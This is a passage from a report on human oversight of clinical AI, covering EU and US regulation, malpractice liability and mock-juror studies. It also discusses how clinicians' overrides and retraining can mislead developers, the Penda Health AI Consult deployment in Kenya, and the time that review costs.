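
Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a clinician to approve each output. It requires people to confirm every output only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Software that adjusts warfarin doses by itself, within limits a clinic sets, could therefore comply if trained staff monitored it and could stop it.

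The article also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Participants in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues could reject any answer but still accepted many wrong ones. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, judging by the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which the doctors had been trained in AI.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of hospitals and other users. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health or safety, they must inform the maker and the authorities and suspend its use.

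These duties come close to the four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues propose, but Article 26 has no explicit requirement to give reviewers enough time. A court or regulator might read "support" as including time. If they don't, a hospital could appoint a qualified reviewer, give them 200 outputs a day and claim to have complied.

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) report in *The EU AI Act* that fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. They cite an EU study in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations.

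### When the oversight duties start

Neither article applies yet. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues gave the deadline as August 2026, but the European Union postponed it in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date depends on why the Act classes a system as high-risk.

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| AI in a regulated product, including most AI medical devices (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |
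| AI for a use on the Act's own list, such as triage of emergency patients (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design, or by August 2, 2030 if intended for public authorities |

Most AI medical devices fall under the 2028 date. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as is the case for the great majority. Industry groups wanted only the medical device rules to govern these products, but legislators refused.

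Under the rule for older systems, a private hospital that installs a scan reader in early 2028 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet the oversight requirements for it. A general chatbot may also fall outside the requirements, even if doctors use it for diagnosis, because the law classifies medical software by the use its maker intends.

The duties could change again before 2028. The Commission can limit requirements that duplicate the device rules, and its December 2025 proposal would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The Omnibus has already weakened a duty that was in force, which required makers and hospitals to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

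### When the maker pays under EU law

The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will affect patients sooner. It covers products that first reach the EU market or enter use on or after December 9, 2026. A correction in May 2026 made the start date one day earlier. The older law still covers claims about earlier products.

The directive explicitly counts software as a product. Patients have to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

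A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single wrong answer may not make a tool defective. If a maker states that its tool finds 90 percent of brain bleeds, a patient whose bleed it missed can't easily argue that the tool was less safe than expected. A patient has a stronger case if the tool works much worse on the hospital's scanner than the maker stated, or if it attaches one patient's result to another's scan.

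Patients rarely have access to the evidence they need, so the directive makes it easier for them to prove a defect. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. From 2028, such a breach could include failing to provide the means of oversight required by Article 14. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

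Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence does not cover defects caused by the manufacturer's software updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A hospital that builds a model for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's, can count as the manufacturer.

Article 13 is the most important provision for reviewers. If a defective tool misses a brain bleed and the radiologist carelessly misses it too, the maker still owes the patient full compensation. National law may let the maker recover part of the money from the radiologist or hospital afterwards. This weakens the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues describe, because a clinician's approval no longer protects the maker from the patient's claim.

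Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and many are late. In August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October, as *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports. Austria's parliament still had no government bill on December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Patients in countries that miss the deadline may not get the full benefit of the new rules at first.

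The directive does not cover careless doctors, who remain subject to each country's own negligence law. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether the EU should revive a plan for separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### When US software escapes device regulation

In the US, a clinician's ability to check a tool helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

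1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

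The law firm Hooper Lundy reproduces the wording of the fourth criterion. Software that reads scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device even if a radiologist can easily check its output. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the relevant guideline and test results may be exempt. The FDA calls these two groups "device" and "non-device" software, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

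New FDA guidance in January 2026 relaxed the third criterion, which had required exempt software to offer a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the guidance does not define "clinically appropriate". The change could make review harder, because a single recommendation can bias a doctor's judgment towards it, whereas a doctor who sees a list has to choose from it.

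The guidance treats urgent decisions under the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the FDA's position that a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently when time is critical. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment will therefore probably still count as a device, though the FDA has not said exactly which decisions are time-critical.

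The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the maker intends and what the software allows, not on whether clinicians actually check. A language model can give reasons and references with its advice, but the reasons may be invented or may not reflect how it reached the answer. Covington describes the guidance as silent on AI, so it is unclear when such an explanation would count as a basis that a doctor can review. The FDA does not check the accuracy of exempt software before sale, so the doctor may be the first independent person to do so.

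### State laws that require a clinician

Several US states require a clinician to make or review particular decisions. These laws have already taken effect:

| State and law | In effect since | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may decide for a health insurer that care is not medically necessary |
| California, AB 3030 | January 2025 | Messages about a patient's health written by generative AI must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them |
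| Texas, SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients they use it |
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | AI may not conduct therapy, and a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan it writes |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | An insurer's medical director must personally review denials based on medical necessity |

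Utah's three classes of clinical AI are still only draft language.

The insurance laws use review to prevent wrongful refusals. An insurer in California can let software approve a hip replacement, but only a clinician can decide to refuse it. This takes less of clinicians' time than reviewing every decision, and it covers the errors most likely to leave a patient without care. The California law on messages instead gives clinics an incentive to review, because they can leave out the notice about AI if they do. It does not specify how long a review should take, so a quick glance might be enough in practice.

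An insurer's own promises can also create a duty. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that the insurer used an algorithm in place of doctors to cut off nursing care for older patients. The insurer had told members in its documents that clinical staff or physicians would make these decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract proceed. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

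### One brain bleed in four versions

US courts have heard few cases on whether a doctor was negligent in following or rejecting modern AI, so most answers have to come from ordinary malpractice law. A patient normally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and harmed them as a result. The standard is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and expert witnesses usually testify about it.

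Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. She has a small bleed in her brain. An AI tool reads her CT scan, and a radiologist makes the final decision.

| AI's answer | Radiologist's response | Result | Main question in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed (right) | Follows it | Treated in time | None, because the AI and the radiologist caused no harm |
| Bleed (right) | Rejects it | Bleed missed | Would a competent radiologist have seen the bleed, or looked again because of the flag? |
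| No bleed (wrong) | Follows it | Bleed missed | Would a competent radiologist have seen the bleed without the AI's help? |
| No bleed (wrong) | Rejects it | Treated in time | None, because the patient came to no harm |

If the radiologist rejects a correct flag, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the software found the bleed. This does not prove negligence, because the tool may flag so many healthy scans that careful radiologists often reject its flags, or the mark on the image may have been ambiguous. The radiologist has a stronger defense if they recorded a second look at the marked area and a reason for rejecting the flag.

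If the radiologist follows the AI's wrong all-clear, that is not a complete defence, because the radiologist still had a duty to read the scan. The radiologist would probably win if most competent colleagues would also have missed the bleed. In both versions, the patient must also show that earlier treatment would probably have led to a better result.

A negligence claim requires harm, so a patient has no claim against a radiologist who accepts the AI's correct flag without opening the scan, or who rejects its wrong all-clear on a lucky guess. A hospital can therefore learn little from lawsuits about how well its reviewers work, because most careless review never leads to one.

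The radiologist's malpractice insurer or the hospital would usually pay any damages. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and it may itself be negligent if it installed a tool without proper testing. Suing the software's maker is harder in the US than under the new EU rules. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Many also accept that a drug or device maker meets its duty to the patient by adequately warning the doctor. If they apply that rule to clinical AI, having a doctor review the software's output could help protect the maker.

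### Unusual advice and a changing standard

The standard of care can also give doctors a reason to override an AI's good advice if it is unusual. Suppose an AI correctly recommends twice the normal dose of a drug. A doctor who gives the normal dose is fairly safe from a claim even if the patient gets worse, because most colleagues would have done the same. Doubling the dose would be much harder to defend if the AI had been wrong.

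What the law expects of clinicians could change as AI becomes a normal part of care. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, propose the term "professional exigibility" for when the law can reasonably expect professionals to use a new capability. They argue that this depends on how well validated the tool is, how accessible it is, and how far it has become part of clinical work. On this view, a radiologist could eventually be at fault for not using AI.

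Courts sometimes require more of doctors than their profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman of 32 had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had not tested her eye pressure earlier because the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The Supreme Court of Washington state still found them negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Most courts give more weight to professional custom, but a patient could similarly argue that a doctor was negligent for not using an accurate AI tool that costs a few dollars per scan.

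### What mock jurors decided

Experiments with mock jurors suggest how a jury might treat the brain-bleed case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the main experiment, led by Michael Bernstein and published in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

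The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient when they had no information about error rates.

| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Radiologists who had rejected a correct AI were worse off than those who had no AI, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist helped them only slightly, and those small differences could be due to chance. A hospital that buys an accurate tool may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk for the errors they still make, even if they make fewer errors overall.

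Participants were more lenient when they were told the AI's error rates. In the brain bleed case, telling them how often the AI's flags were false lowered the share who sided with the patient from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. The effect was smaller in the cancer case. A hospital can use this defence only if it knows the tool's false-alarm rate, which is another reason to measure that rate locally.

The participants read a short description on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers decide whether to settle partly by guessing what a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on a follow-up study, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such results can help hospitals decide whether to buy a tool, how doctors should use it and when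 to settle.

These results suggest that liability could encourage both deference and needless overrides. Like the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule, a radiologist who sees a flag faces more risk from a wrong override than from a needless test. Accepting every flag is therefore safest for the radiologist, even though it makes the review pointless.

When the AI gives an all-clear, the radiologist has the opposite incentive. Agreeing with the AI offers little legal protection if both are wrong, so a worried radiologist may report a possible bleed after seeing a faint shadow that the AI was right to dismiss. In both situations, the legally cautious choice is to report more bleeds and order more tests. This may save some patients whose bleeds would otherwise be missed, but others will have unnecessary scans, costs and anxiety.

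The follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working also affects blame. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed on a CT scan. When the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, nearly 75 percent found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the mistake and the harm were the same.

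Jurors may have taken the second review as a sign of care, although the study did not test why they were more lenient. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings, for example one before the radiologist sees the AI's answer and one after. This might not make patients safer, since answering first did not help participants in the heart-sound experiment. The hospital would still have to pay for the radiologists' extra time.

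## Whether clinicians' corrections improve the system

The fourth argument for keeping a reviewer is that clinicians' corrections show developers where a model fails. If developers act on them, a correction for one patient could help thousands of later ones, which might justify review even if reviewers catch few errors. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) describes several ways of using people's input to train a model. In active learning, for example, the software selects the cases it would learn most from, and experts label them.

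Clinical AI in ordinary use rarely learns from clinicians' corrections. When a radiologist rejects a flag, that changes the patient's report but usually not the model, so the model will make the same mistake on the next similar scan until someone updates it.

### From one correction to a better tool

Suppose software flags a bleed on a brain scan, but the radiologist sees that the bright spot is a harmless calcium deposit. This correction helps later patients only if people complete five steps.

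| Step | Who would normally do it | What it involves here |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Radiologist | Recognising the calcium and rejecting the flag |
| Record | Radiologist, using the hospital's software | Storing the flag, the final decision and the reason |
| Analyse | The department's AI lead or quality team | Noticing that calcium causes many of the false flags |
| Change | The maker, or the hospital for settings it controls | Retraining the model, or changing how staff use it |
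| Test | The maker and the hospital | Checking that there are fewer false flags and no more missed bleeds |

The loop can stop as early as the second step if the software stores the rejection without a reason. Developers can't tell from a bare rejection whether the flag was wrong, in the wrong place, or right but unimportant. Chen and colleagues found that AI systems fixed far more errors when told what was wrong, and that ordinary prose worked as well as a structured form. Their experiment concerned corrections within a single case, but it suggests that a dictated sentence might be enough for developers too.

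Analysing clinicians' corrections needs to be part of someone's job. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* mentions a large clinical centre that set up a radiology AI council for this kind of oversight. Many hospitals seem to start without a plan. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments. Monitoring and rules for stopping the tool were among the less complete areas at launch, and it was often unclear where clinicians should report a disagreement with the AI.

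Yesil Science's *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Researchers who write about a launch may not describe what happened later, so Yesil Science goes too far in concluding that monitoring after launch was entirely absent. Still, a hospital with a good system for collecting corrections would have reason to mention it.

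Even a hospital that finds the cause of an error often can't fix the model, because the maker controls it. The hospital can instead raise the alert threshold, stop using the tool for some patients or warn its radiologists about calcium. It also has to decide when a problem is serious enough to act on, which *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists as an open research question.

### Why override rates do not show how often the AI is wrong

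Software can count overrides automatically, and both *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* include override rates among the things to monitor. But the count combines errors that reviewers caught with right answers that they spoiled. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. If reviewers who override a wrong answer always replace it with the right one, then

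override rate = *e*·*c* + (1 − *e*)·*w*

A hospital that knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. Here are two hospitals that each review 10,000 outputs:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (*e*) | 5% | 10% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 40% | 20% |
| Wrongful override rate (*w*) | 3% | 3.2% |
| AI errors caught | 200 of 500 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Right answers overridden | 285 | 288 |
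| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Wrong answers after review | 585 | 1,088 |

Hospital B's AI is wrong twice as often as Hospital A's, and its reviewers are half as likely to notice an error, yet the override rates are practically the same. Checking every override wouldn't reveal the difference, because reviewers caught 200 errors in each hospital. The hospitals differ in the number of errors that reviewers accepted, which was 300 in Hospital A and 800 in Hospital B.

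To find those errors, a hospital has to take a random sample of all outputs, including accepted ones. Independent clinicians then judge each case without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision, since either could influence them. Where possible, they also use later evidence, such as a follow-up scan. Comparing their answers with the AI's gives *e*, and comparing them with the final decisions gives *c* and *w*.

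With a sample of 1,000 cases, it would be easy to tell these hospitals apart. Hospital A's sample would be expected to contain 50 AI errors, which gives an estimated error rate of about 4 to 6.5 percent. Hospital B's would be expected to contain 100, which gives a range of 8 to 12 percent. The catch rate would be less certain, because only the cases the AI got wrong can be used to estimate it. If Hospital A's reviewers had caught 20 of the 50 errors, their true catch rate could be from 28 to 54 percent.

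### How corrections can mislead retraining

Developers who skip the independent review and treat the clinician's final decision as the right answer can overestimate the AI's accuracy. Hospital B's AI is 90 percent accurate, but it would appear to be about 95 percent accurate because reviewers accepted 95 percent of its outputs.

Retraining the model on these decisions could make it worse, because 288 of the 488 overrides in Hospital B replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Overrides are mostly right only if *e*·*c* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*w*, which is also when review improves accuracy. So if reviewers make the AI's answers less accurate overall, most of their corrections are wrong.

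The 800 errors that Hospital B's reviewers accepted may do more damage. Reviewers' own mistakes partly cancel out over many cases if they are random. The accepted errors all repeat the old model's mistakes, so a new model will tend to learn them. Suppose a model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in 60 patients and doctors accept 45 of these diagnoses. The records will show pneumonia in 45 patients who never had it, and a model trained on those records will diagnose pneumonia more readily. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, warns that retraining on such feedback can amplify errors and increase false positives.

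Good care can also make patient records misleading as training data, and the distortion grows as a model's alerts become more effective. Suppose 100 patients show a pattern of symptoms that would lead to sepsis in 60 of them without treatment. A model flags the patients, doctors give antibiotics early, and only 20 develop sepsis. If a developer retrains the model on these records, it will learn that the pattern carries a 20 percent risk instead of 60 percent. It may then fail to flag the next patients who show the pattern.

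*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) identified the general problem with retraining. When clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model, they also change how often the predicted outcome appears in later data. A model retrained on those data can get worse even if the patients and equipment stay the same.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how much doing so helped. Models got much worse after retraining, even when doctors used them relatively little and the benefit was small.

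Using one model also spoiled the data for later models that predicted related outcomes. For example, if alerts about kidney damage lead to treatment that saves lives, the records will make early kidney trouble look less deadly than it is without treatment. A model later trained on those records to predict deaths will underestimate the danger for patients who don't get that treatment. The simulation can't show how large these effects are in a real hospital, but they require only that doctors act on the model's predictions, as hospitals intend.

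In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected. Developers could then leave those patients out of the training data, but this would remove many of the sickest patients, whom the model most needs to learn about. They could also run the model for some patients and record its predictions without showing them to anyone. This would give cleaner data, but those patients' doctors wouldn't get warnings that might have helped.

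### How clinics in Nairobi changed their tool

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, completed all five steps without retraining a model. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes of clinical officers, who provide most of the care and have three years of training and a one-year internship. The clinician writes first, the AI looks for mistakes, and the clinician decides whether to accept its advice.

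*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool developed. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button for advice. They did so in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge.

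From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. The tool ran silently for the other clinicians, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

Penda used the first month to find problems. Staff collected comments in surveys and online meetings, and watched clinicians at work in every clinic. They learned that answers arrived too late to be useful because so many clinicians were using the tool at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the thresholds for alerts and rewrote the instructions to GPT-4o so that it stopped suggesting tests the clinics didn't have.

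Penda's main measure was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, in effect an override rate for the most serious advice. At first it was 35 to 40 percent, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. The alerts might have been bad, clinicians might not have been reading them, or they might not have been appearing. Penda reviewed the alerts and found most of them sound, so it focused on changing what clinicians did. Colleagues coached them, managers told them how they compared with their peers, and those who wrote their notes after the patient had left learned to write them during the visit. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others.

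To test whether care had improved, 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The table starts on March 1, after the first month. Its error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
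| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in errors were only 6 percent for diagnosis and 4 percent for treatment. Korom and colleagues take the later improvement as evidence that coaching matters. They may well be right, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and Penda changed the software as well as coaching the clinicians. For errors in choosing tests, the reduction was slightly larger in the first month than later.

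Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The doctors rated written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Patients did not clearly benefit. Among those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8 percent of the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, and the difference could be due to chance. The later randomised trial at Penda's clinics found no significant difference in treatment failures. OpenAI paid for the 2025 study and took part in the analysis.

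The ratings show why Penda needed more than an override rate. When clinicians left a red alert about the diagnosis unresolved, the doctors found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of visits, compared with 21 percent when the final signal was green. An unresolved alert was a useful warning, although more than half of those diagnoses were acceptable. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about the same whether the signal was red or green, so unresolved alerts about tests were a poor guide to the quality of care.

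*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that experts in the randomised trial also judged 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Even if these included all 232 ignored alerts, clinicians had followed some or all of the advice in the other 484 cases.

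Most of the alerts are correct, so it makes sense to encourage clinicians to accept them. But a clinic that rewards clinicians for resolving every alert also rewards them for accepting the few that are wrong. The clinic could avoid this by counting an unresolved alert against a clinician only if an independent reviewer had judged the alert correct. It would still need to review visits without alerts to find out what the AI had missed.

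Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 study, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain. AI Consult had raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs, but it was running silently, so the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on clinicians' screens. Reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. They found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

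### What an independent review of the first version found

Penda had decided to expand AI Consult partly because of its own safety audit of the first version. Its quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough notes to judge. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later had a panel of trained doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians were still using the first version. They report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the visits, or 7.8 percent.

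Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. If 7.8 percent of the audited cases had contained harmful advice, the probability of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 cases with major safety concerns, and that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. A hospital estimating its AI's error rate should therefore define an error in advance and have people outside the project do some of the reviewing.

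In this deployment, clinicians seemed more willing to take bad advice than good. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58 percent) reached the final notes, whereas the tool helped reduce the risk in only 22 percent of the visits where the clinicians' first notes had raised a safety concern. The difference may arise partly because the AI's major errors often consisted of endorsing a mistake the clinician had already made, so a clinician who ignored the tool would still appear to have adopted its harmful advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

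### Changing a regulated device

Penda could rewrite its tool's instructions within weeks, and Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the version in the randomised trial fell outside its authority. Makers of regulated devices have less freedom. In the US, they normally have to make a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that learned about the calcium problem might therefore put off fixing it.

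In December 2022 Congress created a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new submission. The FDA asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model on scans that contain calcium deposits
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the minimum results the new version must achieve and how hospitals will receive it
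- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks

If the new version fails the agreed tests, the maker can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to look for tumours, would normally need a new submission. Hospitals still need to know when the model has changed, because reviewers may have learned to expect the old version's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking versions and being able to restore the previous one if safety problems appear.

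A plan permits improvements but doesn't require anyone to collect the corrections that would show which ones are needed. Its tests also depend on having correct answers. If the maker tests the new version against ordinary hospital records, in which reviewers have accepted many of the old version's errors, a model that repeats those errors could pass. The maker needs test cases labelled by clinicians who haven't seen the AI's answers, so some of the most useful human work happens outside routine review.

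## What review costs and how to review only some cases

Every check takes a clinician's time and may make the patient wait. The time needed varies greatly between tasks. A radiologist can often read a mammogram in less than half a minute, but a doctor who approves an AI's whole consultation may need more than half the time it would take to hold the consultation.

### How long a check takes

Norway's breast screening programme, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, records how long each reading takes. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, analysed about 438,000 readings from 2024. The median reading time was 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds. A radiologist who checked an AI's answer by looking at the images properly would probably need about as long.

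If AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, the number of readings would halve. Hovda and colleagues allowed a full minute per reading and estimated that this would save 3.3 of the 6.5 working years that Norwegian radiologists spend reading mammograms each year. But reading is a small part of their job, so the saving is only 4.5 percent of all radiologists' work at the breast centres. Recalling a woman for more tests takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so by the same figures, the whole saving would disappear if AI raised the recall rate from 3.2 to about 4.9 percent.

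Watching an AI while it works takes much longer. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE interviewed 100 real patients by text chat before urgent care appointments in Boston. A doctor watched every chat live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or the AI might cause harm. No doctor had to stop a chat, but each one still took up a doctor's time from start to finish, and the same doctor then talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

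Having no stops in 100 chats doesn't show that the doctors were unnecessary, because the true rate of stops could still be 3 or 4 percent. The clinic had also excluded patients who needed emergency care or had mental health complaints.

### Approving an AI's consultations afterwards

A doctor can review a consultation afterwards without having been present. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement on 60 scenarios played by actors. A version of AMIE built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash interviewed each patient by text, with instructions not to give a diagnosis or personal advice. It then wrote a medical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. An experienced primary care doctor could read the conversation, edit the note and the message, and send the message or ask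 for a follow-up consultation.

This oversight took doctors about 40 percent less time than a full consultation by text. The time for full consultations came from an earlier study with other doctors, and consulting by typing may be slow, so the time saved over an ordinary appointment is unknown. Reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

The extra time did not reliably improve the diagnoses. Independent doctors judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Among clinicians who had interviewed the same actors under the same rules, edits improved the diagnoses of early-career doctors in 12 scenarios and those of nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10.

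This is to be expected, because reviewers of AMIE's cases had more correct diagnoses that they could change to wrong ones. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 82 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the early-career doctors and 63 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues add that regression towards the mean may explain part of the pattern, since a very good answer has little room to improve.

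Review did help in other ways. The doctors consistently corrected made-up details in AMIE's output. Their edits also improved the follow-up plans but tended to worsen the choice of tests. Nobody had trained the doctors for the task, so practised reviewers might do better. Google paid for the study, and Google employees took part in it.

Some services involve doctors more closely in the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. This catches errors sooner, but the number of patients Mo can serve depends on how many doctors are on duty.

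### Alerts that are worth the interruption

Alerts interrupt clinicians' other work, and the staff time they take up depends on how many are false. In Wong and colleagues' evaluation of Epic's second sepsis score, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about four to eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. If an assessment took five minutes, that would be roughly 20 to 40 minutes for each patient with sepsis, including those whose infection staff had already noticed.

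A high number of alerts can still be worth the time they take. In the Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who triggered many alerts had longer visits but also a greater reduction in treatment errors. They call this a trade-off between quality and time that needs more study. The number of alerts was not randomly assigned, so those clinicians may have differed in other ways, such as having more room to improve.

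### How much delay review could cause

A small 2023 trial has become a common example of how slow doctors can be. Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and his co-authors cite it in their JAMA essay in favour of autonomous AI. The trial concerned insulin for type 2 diabetes, which clinicians usually adjust in steps until the patient's morning blood sugar reaches a target.

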